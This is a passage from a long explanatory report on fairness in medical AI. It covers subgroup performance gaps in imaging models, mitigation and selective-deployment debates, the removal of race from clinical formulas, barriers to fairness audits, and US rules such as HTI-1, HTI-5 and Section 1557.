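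Within the Boston data, models trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in the share of cases missed between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several correction methods closed this gap with little loss of overall performance. But the models with fairer error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, as expected from the conflict between fairness measures.

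Overall performance in Boston was a good guide to overall performance at the other hospitals, but fairness in Boston was a poor guide to fairness elsewhere. The researchers compared fairness gaps in Boston with those at the other hospitals for 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping. In five of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. One model trained on Stanford's X-rays was about equally likely to call sick women and sick men healthy. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left it 3.2 points higher for women.

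A developer therefore cannot simply pick the model with the smallest gap on its own data. Across 42 tests on outside data, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps on average by picking the models that encoded the least demographic information. They add that minimizing this information would be wrong where a demographic characteristic is a cause of the disease, as sex is for breast cancer.

The problem persists in newer and larger models. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a general-purpose chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists on five datasets. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than the radiologists'.

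Much recent work uses artificial images to fill gaps in the data. A generator learns from real X-rays and produces new ones, for example of a disease in a group with few recorded cases. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reported in 2024 that this helped on data from a different institution, and *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reported gains in both in April 2026. If these results hold up, the method offers a way to avoid levelling down. However, the generator learns only from images of real patients, so it may reproduce errors in the original data about a small group.

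*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, which also uses artificial X-rays, noted in November 2025 that fairness-aware training often fails on outside data and can reduce overall performance. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* treats success on independent data as much stronger evidence than success on the developer's own data, but not as a substitute for testing in clinical use.

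### A separate threshold for each group

Lowering the decision threshold for a badly served group requires no retraining, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose group B also includes 1,900 people without the disease, and the lower threshold raises their false positive rate from 5% to 12%. The tool then finds 22 more cases and flags 133 more healthy people for follow-up. This is a good trade-off if follow-up means a second look at a scan, but perhaps a bad one if it means surgery.

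Bowel cancer screening has already tried separate cut-offs for women and men, without AI. The usual test measures blood in a stool sample, and people above a cut-off are referred for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Women tend to have less blood in their samples, so a single cut-off misses more of their cancers. Abdulrahman and Trengove contrast the United Kingdom's single cut-off of 120 micrograms per gram with Sweden's cut-offs of 40 for women and 80 for men. The Swedish programme detects cancer more equally between women and men, but more of its colonoscopies find nothing.

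The United Kingdom could also have equalised detection by raising the cut-off for men, which would have needed no extra colonoscopies. Abdulrahman and Trengove reject this as levelling down. They recommend lowering a group's threshold only where follow-up is low-risk, a clinician checks the result before anything serious happens, and a test has shown that the group is underdiagnosed.

Separate thresholds are more contentious when the groups are racial. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines discrimination as treating like cases differently without a significant enough moral reason, and people disagree about which reasons are significant enough. If a tool's scores are well calibrated, separate thresholds could give two patients with the same risk different care because of their race. But if the scores understate risk in one group, a lower threshold for that group brings equally sick patients closer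 to equal treatment. Abdulrahman and Trengove support adjusting for race to make up for inadequate care, but not on the assumption that races differ biologically.

### Withholding the tool from a group

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, consider what to do with a tool that works well for most patients but badly for a group for which there is little data. The developer can delay it for everyone, release it for everyone, or release it only for the groups it serves well, which they call selective deployment.

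Their simplest case is a tool from the University of Cambridge that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare under different treatments. It draws on data from almost a million women. Only about one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women, and the disease differs between the sexes, so the researchers left men out. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the decision as follows:

1. The tool can help many women now.
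2. Men who cannot use it are no worse off than before.
3. Men who did use it could come to harm, because there is too little data on them.
4. Therefore, offering it only to women is better than offering it to everyone or to nobody.

Dark-skinned patients with melanoma are a harder case, because past injustice may help explain why data on them is scarce. Google's DermAssist, a phone app for skin conditions, used a model trained on 16,530 samples, of which 46 showed the darkest skin type. The validation set had one such sample out of 4,146. Nobody has published how well the app works in practice, so Vandersluis and Savulescu argue hypothetically. If it helped light-skinned users but did more harm than good to dark-skinned ones, they would offer it only to light-skinned users for the time being, provided that the developer explained the exclusion openly and urgently gathered the missing data,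 and that excluded patients got easier, subsidised access to clinicians. If the app only raised too many false alarms for dark-skinned users, it might still benefit them, and everyone should have it, along with accuracy figures for their group.

Critics fear that exclusion will fall on already disadvantaged groups, because those that medicine has neglected are the most likely to be missing from the data. *Generalization* warns that repeatedly sending these patients elsewhere could propagate the injustice. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that benefits to worse-off people deserve extra, but not unlimited, weight. On this view, a large enough benefit to light-skinned patients can justify offering them the tool first.

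The second premise, that excluded patients are no worse off, is the most open to challenge because it holds only while their existing care stays as good as it was. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, raises the problem of declining human expertise. If dermatologists come to rely on AI for most patients and lose practice, the patients they must diagnose without it could get worse care than before.

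Vandersluis and Savulescu admit that companies could also misuse the option to exclude groups, by building a cheap version for the majority and making a vague promise about everyone else. They want regulators to check that each exclusion has a scientific reason and that the developer carries out its plan to end it. Some groups are also hard to exclude, because the patients for whom a model works badly may not match any recorded category, and software for recognising unfamiliar cases is often unreliable. Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying the tool for everyone where exclusion is unworkable.

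Their argument is convincing when the disease is rare, the exclusion is temporary and the tool adds to existing care. They caution against extending it to common diseases such as diabetes, where developers have ample opportunity to collect the missing data.

### Safety nets, warnings and withdrawal

In *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) propose a middle course in which every patient gets the tool, but the hospital adds safeguards for groups the tool may serve badly and uses data from clinical use to improve it.

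England's health service takes a similar approach with DERM, an AI system that checks skin lesions for cancer. Hospitals can eventually let it work autonomously, but NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the service, asks for a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains that DERM has performed similarly in these groups so far, but they account for few of the cases. The reviews are to continue throughout three years of evidence gathering. They add a safeguard where evidence is lacking without denying anyone the tool, but they take up specialists' time and work only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software.

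Warning users about a gap is easier than closing it. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised DermaSensor, a device for examining skin lesions, in 2024, it noted limited data on sensitivity in darker skin and advised caution, according to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*. Figures for each group are more useful to a doctor than general advice to be cautious, which is hard to act on. Suppose 5% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and a tool wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both. If its sensitivity is 92% in one group, a patient in that group with a negative result still has a 0.5% risk of disease. If its sensitivity is 70% in the other, the risk is 1.7%, which may be enough to justify another test. But reliable figures require data on each group, and warnings are often issued because those data are lacking.

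A hospital should abandon the tool if it does worse than existing care for some patients and the hospital can neither reliably exclude those patients nor provide a safety net for them. If the tool merely helps one group less than another, abandoning it is another form of levelling down.

### Race in clinical formulas

The best-documented case of institutions acting on a fairness concern is the removal of race from clinical formulas. Most of these formulas are fixed equations with a few inputs and no machine learning, so they are much easier to change than an image model. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from tools for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. *The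 Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools.

The kidney formula estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, mainly from the level of creatinine, a waste product. Older versions raised the estimate for Black patients, on the assumption that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. The 2009 version multiplied it by 1.159, so a result of 18 became 21. American patients generally start building up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the adjustment could keep a Black patient off the list while a White patient with the same test result joined it. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how this delayed transplants for years.

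A new equation without race appeared in 2021, and twelve health systems around Philadelphia adopted it and dropped race from three other tools. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients then moved onto or up the transplant list. Of these, 63 received a kidney during 2023, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). These are real changes in care, but the figures have no comparison group, and some of the 63 might have received a kidney anyway. Donor kidneys are also scarce, so although the reform made the order of the list fairer, some patients now wait longer.

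Accuracy is also disputed. AJMC, an American managed-care journal, reported on an analysis of 62,000 adults that raises doubts about the new equation's accuracy for Black patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that two medical societies refused to remove race from their calculators, one for thoracic surgery and one for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

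Lung tests show how one change can help and harm the same people. Doctors compare the amount of air a patient breathes out with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. They used to expect a lower amount from Black patients, which could hide disease. In 2022, researchers published an equation that averages across racial groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that it moves the expected amount for Black adults about 62% of the way towards the amount for White adults.

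Suppose the old expected figures were 3.0 litres for a Black patient and 3.5 for a White one. The new figure is about 3.3 for both, so a Black patient who breathes out 2.6 litres drops from 87% of the expected amount to 79%. The lower percentage makes a diagnosis or a disability payment more likely. It can also keep the patient from working as a firefighter or having an operation for lung cancer, since both may require good lung function. US workplace rules of 1978 required a racial adjustment for cotton workers, to protect Black applicants from being turned away.

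Health systems have been slow to adopt even a short equation. By 2023, seven health systems working with CERCA, New York City's coalition against racism in clinical algorithms, had dropped race from one of three priority tools. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and American pharmacy organisations were still urging clinicians to use the race-free kidney equation in medication decisions. McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, writes that health systems have adopted the equation unevenly.

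Adibi and Sadatsafavi credit medical student activists with starting this movement, which did not begin with routine testing. They say it gained momentum after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also examined seven key documents in which medical societies reconsidered the use of race in their formulas, and found that none cited the leading research on algorithmic fairness or used its terms.

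### Do patients end up healthier?

Almost no direct evidence shows that routine fairness evaluation improves patients' health. The imaging studies measure errors on stored images. The Philadelphia figures cover transplants and places on a waiting list. They were recorded after a campaign against a known flaw, so they cannot show what regular testing of every tool would achieve. Yang and colleagues say that deploying a fair model does not guarantee equitable outcomes.

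Even when a hospital acts on a test result, patients benefit only if clinicians then treat them differently and the improvement lasts when the equipment and the mix of patients change.

Researchers could study whether subgroup evaluation reduces missed and delayed diagnoses by introducing it at a group of hospitals at different times, in random order, and comparing these errors in each patient group before and after. Such a trial would need many hospitals, because serious gaps may be uncommon at any one of them and harm can take years to appear. Until someone runs one, the case for routine testing rests mainly on the ethical arguments.

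## What keeps developers and hospitals from doing it?

Developers of medical AI mostly cite a lack of suitable data, while hospitals mostly cite a lack of staff. Surveys and interviews support both explanations. Commercial secrecy and fear of lawsuits may matter as much, but researchers have mostly questioned academics and hospital staff, so there is less evidence about companies' motives.

### Developers' reasons

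Vorisek, Stellmach and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias in Health Care*, surveyed 151 developers in late 2021, 92% of them in Germany and 69% working in science rather than in industry or clinics. They asked the 132 who did not rate their own project "very fair" what stood in the way of fairness. The most common answers were a lack of fair data (68%), of guidelines (49%) and of knowledge (45%). Only 9% blamed a lack of support from superiors or institutions.

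Half of the respondents used data from a single centre, which limits testing to the groups that the hospital treats and records. Some developers may also lack sociodemographic data because they never asked for them, since only 35% knew that collecting these data could help prevent bias.

Most of the expert frameworks appeared after this survey, so fewer developers might now complain about missing guidelines, but some developers and researchers still wanted clearer ones in 2024. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups held that year with 13 people at five American academic institutions. Participants also asked for checklists and shared data. They had learned AI ethics informally, and one who had studied ethics at medical school began to apply it to machine learning only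 when journal reviewers raised it. They also said research groups put accuracy before ethics. More than half of the participants were graduate students or research assistants, who seldom decide what a project spends its time on.

Developers in other fields describe similar priorities. Of 26 AI practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 12 reported little or no fairness evaluation, and 11 reported using standard performance measures instead. Fairness often ranked below model performance, deadlines and product features.

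Some people in the field also doubt that bias is much of a problem. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* draws on interviews with developers, clinicians, regulators and others. Most considered bias a problem, but a few denied that it was, and some thought the benefits of AI outweighed any harm from bias. Better data would not persuade a developer with either of these views to test for bias.

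### What an audit costs

The most detailed published figures on how long fairness audits take come from Stanford. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models that predict death within a year, which clinicians use to decide whom to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. One model was Stanford's own and the other came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The audits took 88 hours of staff time for cancer inpatients, 111 for general inpatients and 145 for primary care, an average of 115. Each took eight to ten months to complete.

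Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years. In primary care, collecting these answers took more time than the analysis:

| Task in the primary care audit | Hours |
|---|---|
| Calculating how many patients the audit needed | 25 |
| Obtaining research ethics approval | 9 |
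| Collecting clinicians' judgements | 60 |
| Extracting the model's predictions | 1 |
| Processing and analysing the data | 41 |
| Presenting the results and surveying decision makers | 9 |
| Total | 145 |

Organising bags of chocolates to thank the clinicians took 26 of the 60 hours. Reworking code and slides took an average of 40 of the 115 hours, so Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours.

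The work found a possible gap. Among cancer inpatients, Epic's model flagged 28 of the 105 cases that doctors considered at risk, but only 2 of 22 among Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other". The numbers are small, and the doctors' judgements could be biased.

Hospitals would struggle to audit every tool this way. Elion, a company that helps health systems vet technology, interviewed leaders from more than 20 of them. According to its *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025), over 75% of the systems had two or fewer full-time staff dedicated to AI governance, and most received four to six new AI proposals a month. At 75 hours each, auditing every proposal would take 3,600 to 5,400 hours a year. Two full-time employees work about 3,600 hours a year, so they would have no time left for tools already in use. Not every proposal needs an audit this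 thorough, and Elion has a commercial interest in the problem, but hospitals would still be short of staff even if these figures were considerably off.

A fuller assessment also requires more than statistical tests. Slides from DIHI (2024), the Duke team behind the hospital equity framework HEAAL, list 37 procedures for assessing an existing tool, 13 of which concern the tool's scope and intended use. At Stanford, Mahamadou and colleagues needed 20 individual interviews and two patient focus groups to review the ethics of three tools.

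Small hospitals have less to spend on AI oversight. In a commercial poll of 182 hospital leaders in late 2025, published in Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* and reported by Advisory Board (2025), small hospitals gave AI governance and safety a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets for 2026, against 6.8% in large health systems. The systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* concludes that most hospitals lack the trained staff and infrastructure they need, but cautions that the studies it covers do not prove that this shortage causes the other failures in oversight.

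### What the seller keeps back

A hospital with enough staff may still be unable to test a purchased tool. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* notes that NHS buying rules require evidence of safety and effectiveness but don't require companies to disclose their datasets or training methods in full, so hospitals depend largely on the manufacturer's own evidence. Even Stanford could not retrieve the past daily predictions of Epic's model, so an employee with special access had to extract the scores as they stood on a single day.

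For *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people in the United States and United Kingdom, mostly radiology staff involved in governing AI. A British radiologist said that the legally agreed buying process lets a hospital score a supplier's written evidence but has no step for trying the tool on local data. Several interviewees said that manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods. Some buyers do not know to ask for one. One interviewee recalled a radiologist who took a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, as proof that the product would work on the hospital's own patients.

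Few hospitals seem to ask companies for results by patient group, which may give companies little reason to prepare them. In *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 people at 13 American centres, one leader said that smaller hospitals "typically just take the vendor package", though this is second-hand testimony.

AI can also enter a hospital without a purchasing review. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees review new tools but not the AI features that suppliers switch on inside existing software. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that warns colleges about struggling students, describes the same problem with subscriptions, cheap purchases and donations. It also found that how an institution bought the software determined in advance which fairness corrections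 it could try.

### Nobody's job

Interviewees in the radiology study broadly agreed that the clinician is responsible for the patient, but disagreed about who should check whether a tool keeps working. Some suggested the department, and others a central hospital group, the NHS or an independent body. One American radiologist's department was short of resources and trusted the vendors to report performance. In the Black Book poll, 33% of respondents cited unclear ownership among the IT, quality and compliance teams, according to Outsource Accelerator.

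When someone does this work, it is often a volunteer. Ganesh and colleagues found clinicians, and sometimes medical students, governing AI in their own time. A committee that depends on volunteers is in a weak position to refuse a tool, and one member feared that colleagues would bypass a committee that refused too forcefully.

Fairness is even easier to neglect than general performance. Interviewers asked people at the 13 academic centres about equity last, to see whether anyone would raise it unprompted. People from nine centres mentioned concerns about equity or bias, but only four centres had made it a priority. They had generally done so because of one person's interest or dedication, so the testing may stop if that person leaves.

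### Why silence can pay

If a company publishes results that show a large gap between two groups, competitors can use the figures in their sales pitches, and an injured patient's lawyer can use them in court. A rival that never compared the groups appears to have no gap. Without an agreed pass mark, the company that published its results cannot reply that its product met the standard.

This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Interviewees in both countries told Ganesh and colleagues that liability and professional reputation could deter hospitals from sharing performance data. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* cites another scholar's judgement, not a measurement, that commercial priorities draw attention away from the problems AI tools cause. Only two of the 22 radiology interviewees and 22 of the 151 developers in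 the mainly German survey came from industry. Nobody has established how many companies compute results by group and keep them private.

American politics may now discourage teams from evaluating fairness, or from describing their work that way. When Lu and colleagues surveyed decision makers at Stanford in 2022, nine of ten responses cited academic medicine's push for racial equity as a reason to make audits standard. The respondents were all co-authors of the paper, so they were hardly typical. The push for racial equity has since met strong opposition, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. A team that depends on federal grants now has a reason to drop fairness evaluation, or to present the same test as quality control. Most of the interviews with American academics and hospital leaders took place before the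 order, so they cannot show how often teams have done either.

### Contract clauses

A hospital's contract can require the supplier to provide results by group, allow tests on local data and announce changes to the model. Templates for such clauses have existed for years. Route Fifty's *AI-enabled health care* (2022) describes a toolkit for government health care buyers with ready-made clauses on transparency and bias, and Health Tech Equity's *Healthcare Procurement Guide* helps buyers draft similar language. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (2026) adds sample clauses and an equity checklist to complete before buying.

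Contract clauses address secrecy only if the supplier agrees to them. A large health system can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a small hospital tied to one supplier's record system has little leverage unless it negotiates jointly with others. A right to audit also does not help a hospital that has nobody to carry out the audit.

Runquist's article, written for health system leaders, also assigns specific decisions to individual leadership roles. Dividing decisions this way costs little and would make clear who is responsible for testing, though that person would still need staff.

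### Shared laboratories and shared data

An assurance laboratory would test tools for many hospitals, so they would not each have to repeat the work. Some of the radiology staff wanted something like this, and one complained that AI has no equivalent of *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household products. A laboratory could spread the cost of an audit over hundreds of buyers and would be clearly responsible for carrying it out.

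If developers choose and pay the laboratory that tests their algorithms, it has a reason to go easy on them, since a strict laboratory may lose customers. Large technology companies that help to write the tests may favour methods that suit their own products or that smaller rivals cannot afford. A hospital that runs a laboratory may also be judging algorithms that compete with its own. The Coalition for Health AI, which suggested such laboratories, includes both companies and health systems. Public funding would reduce these conflicts, as would a rule that someone other than the developer chooses the laboratory and that the laboratory publishes every result, including failures.

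Hospitals could also pool their records into shared test datasets, which could include enough cases from small groups and give developers data on patients they would never otherwise see. But the hospitals would have to record ethnicity and other characteristics in compatible ways, and Ganesh and colleagues note that British rules on health information can delay researchers' access for years. Developers who can test repeatedly against the same records may also end up tuning their models to them. Hospitals would still need to do some local testing with either remedy.

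### Software and lighter rules

Software toolkits calculate fairness measures automatically, but only 29% of the developers in the survey by Vorisek and colleagues had heard of such software, so wider use could help. Stanford's primary care audit took 145 hours, however, and a toolkit would have saved at most the 66 hours spent on sample size and analysis. It also could not have improved the demographic records, and eight of the ten survey responses at Stanford listed the poor quality of those records as a barrier.

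Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that treat many poor or uninsured patients. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* argues that if every clinic must meet the same technical standards, those with the fewest resources may have to go without AI that could help their patients. The tiered approach would keep clinician review, transparency and awareness of bias everywhere, while allowing simpler paperwork, phased audits and shared resources.

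A lighter tier risks giving the least-tested care to patients who are already poorly represented in developers' data. It is defensible if someone else, such as the supplier or a shared laboratory, does the testing that the hospital is excused from. Small hospitals can still do some of the work. North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, set up its own AI committee to make adoption safer and more transparent (Batchelder and Dale, 2026). Such a committee can ask a supplier for results by patient group even if it cannot produce them itself.

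None of these measures fully removes the advantage that a company withholding its fairness figures has over one that publishes them. Removing it would require every competitor to publish the same figures, which only very large buyers or a regulator could demand.

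## What do laws and regulators require?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom limits how much worse a medical AI system may perform for one group of patients than for another. Some rules require developers to disclose results by group, and others ban discrimination without prescribing a test for it. The most detailed American disclosure rule ends on 28 December 2026, and its closest European equivalent does not yet apply to medical devices.

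| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Is subgroup evaluation required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 (US) | Developers of certified health record software | Disclose 31 source attributes and manage risks | Partly: a fairness result on the developer's own test data | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Section 1557 (US) | Hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funds | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks of discrimination | No | In force |
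| Device law (US) | Device manufacturers | Show that the device is safe and effective | No, but draft guidance recommends it | In force; the guidance is not binding |
| AI Act (EU) | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Examine data for bias and document accuracy for specific groups | In effect yes, with no set measure or limit | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| Device law (UK) | Device manufacturers | Show that the device is safe and performs as intended | No, but the regulator asks how companies address bias | In force |

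### The American disclosure rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to the National Law Review, more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, so a condition of certification affects nearly every hospital.

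ONC added such a condition for predictive tools in its HTI-1 rule. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024) presented the change as part of "health equity by design", which means considering equity from the start of a technology's development. Users would be able to find out what data a tool was trained on and whether anyone had tested it for fairness. From January 2025, developers had to supply 31 source attributes for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that came with their certified software.

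The regulation, which ONC reproduces in *Decision support interventions* (2024), includes 11 attributes relevant to fairness. For some of them, the software could indicate that the information was not available.

| Source attribute | Was "not available" a permitted answer? |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health assessments as inputs | No |
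| How well the training data represents patients by these characteristics | No |
| The developer's approach to making the output fair | No |
| The developer's approach to managing, reducing or eliminating bias | No |
| Fairness in test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| How, and how often, someone monitors the tool's fairness over time | No |
| The outside data or setting in which someone assessed validity and fairness | Yes |
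| How well the outside data represents patients by the characteristics above | Yes |
| Fairness in outside data | Yes |
| Fairness in local data | Yes |
| How often someone corrects the tool's performance after finding a risk to validity or fairness | Yes |

HTI-1 required developers to do a basic fairness evaluation on their own test data, but only encouraged external and local evaluations. A developer could therefore lawfully answer that nobody had assessed the tool's fairness at any other hospital.

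Even the internal requirement was loose, because the regulation did not define fairness or specify a measure, a minimum number of patients or the groups to compare. A developer that compared only men and women could have met the requirement, even if the tool performed much worse for patients of one ethnicity.

Label bias could also have gone unnoticed, because a developer could report fairness measured against a faulty label, such as medical spending in the care-management algorithm. Another attribute, the description of what the tool's output represents, might have helped a hospital more, because it could have shown that the score predicted cost.

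HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. They had to analyse eight characteristics, including fairness, safety and reliability, and take steps to reduce the risks they found. They also needed policies for acquiring, managing and using data. Neither this duty nor the source attributes obliged a developer to close a performance gap or withhold a tool that had one.

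Developers had to give only "a limited set of identified users" at each customer access to the disclosures, and they had to publish only a summary of their risk management. Outside researchers therefore had no general right to collect the fairness results and compare products.

Tools from other companies were largely exempt. A hospital could enter another company's source attributes into its certified software, but the developer of that software did not have to obtain them. ONC had proposed requiring the software to show when these attributes were missing, but it dropped the requirement, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports.

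### Why the agency is withdrawing it

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes and the risk management duty, less than a year after they took effect. It explained its reasons in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), published under its name at the time, ASTP/ONC.

The main reason was lack of use. Software developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read the attributes while caring for patients. The office knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened them. It also knew of no case in which the attributes had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test an algorithm on local data.

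When ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that better information would help hospitals choose more accurate tools, and that more sensitive sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025, however, it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

Developers of certified software also complained that they had to meet these requirements while other companies selling similar AI did not. The office acknowledged that its legal powers did not let it treat similar products alike.

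Finally, the office cited President Trump's January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which required agencies to review actions taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. ONC conceded that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before the Biden order, but it considered their aims closely aligned with that order.

ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026). It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The decision support criterion remains in revised form, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes its source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date and the risk management requirements. The government's expected saving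 of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the AI provisions cost.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, summarises the reasons ONC gave in the rule: clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal anti-discrimination rule.

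### The objections

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed this part of the proposal. Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers when it judged the attributes, because the attributes were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy AI tools, govern their use and check their safety.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) warned that uncertainty about which tools suit a doctor's patients could undermine clinicians' trust and raise the cost of liability. ACP (2026) suggested that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), if it found the existing system unsatisfactory, replace it with one that matched oversight to risk and held developers accountable. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) also wrote to ONC about the proposal and compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

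The objection about readers is convincing, because the regulation required access for a limited set of users at each hospital and never depended on every doctor reading the attributes at the bedside. The lack of public evidence is also a weak argument, since staff would have opened the attributes inside private software, where outsiders could not see them do so. The office's source for what clinicians did was a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that the rule bound. In October 2026, the association welcomed the final rule's adoption of several of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026).

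But ONC was right that the benefits remained unproven. A hospital committee could have received all 31 attributes and still bought the tool it would have chosen without them. ONC could have surveyed hospitals or waited for research before deciding, which would have been a better test than the absence of published examples after one year.

ONC accepted a similar objection elsewhere in the rule. It had proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters disagreed. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), from the Free Markets Report, an investment newsletter that favours the rule, notes that small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least bargaining power to get those features into contracts. They have the same disadvantage when they ask a supplier for results by patient group.

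After 28 December, developers may continue to supply the attributes voluntarily. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand all 31 in their purchase contracts and to demand them again whenever a supplier updates the model. Hospitals will have to negotiate individually for information that all customers used to receive.

The December 2025 proposal could also have made groups harder to identify. ONC wanted to stop requiring certified software to support several items of patients' personal information, and ACP called the removal of demographic requirements concerning. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) does not include the patient demographics criterion in its list of clinical criteria that the final rule changes.

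### American anti-discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It applies to hospitals, clinics and many insurers, but generally not to the companies that sell them software.

A 2024 regulation under this law, 45 CFR 92.210, applies it to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything an organisation uses to support clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, organisations have had a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts both to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

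What counts as reasonable depends on the organisation. When the health department issued the regulation, it said it might consider an organisation's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating tools. A large academic centre would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic, but neither has to calculate sensitivity or calibration by group.

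The duty to identify tools covers many risk scores, because age and sex are common inputs. But it does not cover tools that discriminate without using a protected characteristic, as the care-management algorithm did. Many models that analyze X-rays or skin photographs also fall outside it, because their only input is the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to these tools, but a hospital that never compares a tool's results by group is unlikely to learn that the tool discriminates.

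The regulation could also encourage hospitals to replace a tool that uses ethnicity with one that doesn't, even if some patients would be worse off, like the Asian participants in the diabetes study by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues. A hospital that wants to reduce discrimination has to test both versions.

HTI-5 makes it harder for hospitals to comply with the anti-discrimination rule because it removes the source attributes, which covered the protected characteristics a tool used and what the developer had done about bias. ONC justified the removal partly by pointing to that rule, but hospitals need much of the same information to follow it. From 28 December, they will have to get that information from the supplier in some other way.

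The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces Section 1557 by investigating complaints and reviewing organisations' compliance, and the government can ultimately withdraw federal funds. Complaints will rarely reveal a performance gap. In 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity but left the provision on decision tools in place.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. Most performance gaps in medical AI would fall into this category. A hospital still has a legal duty to make reasonable efforts, but it has less reason to fear an investigation if it does little.

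### Devices and the FDA

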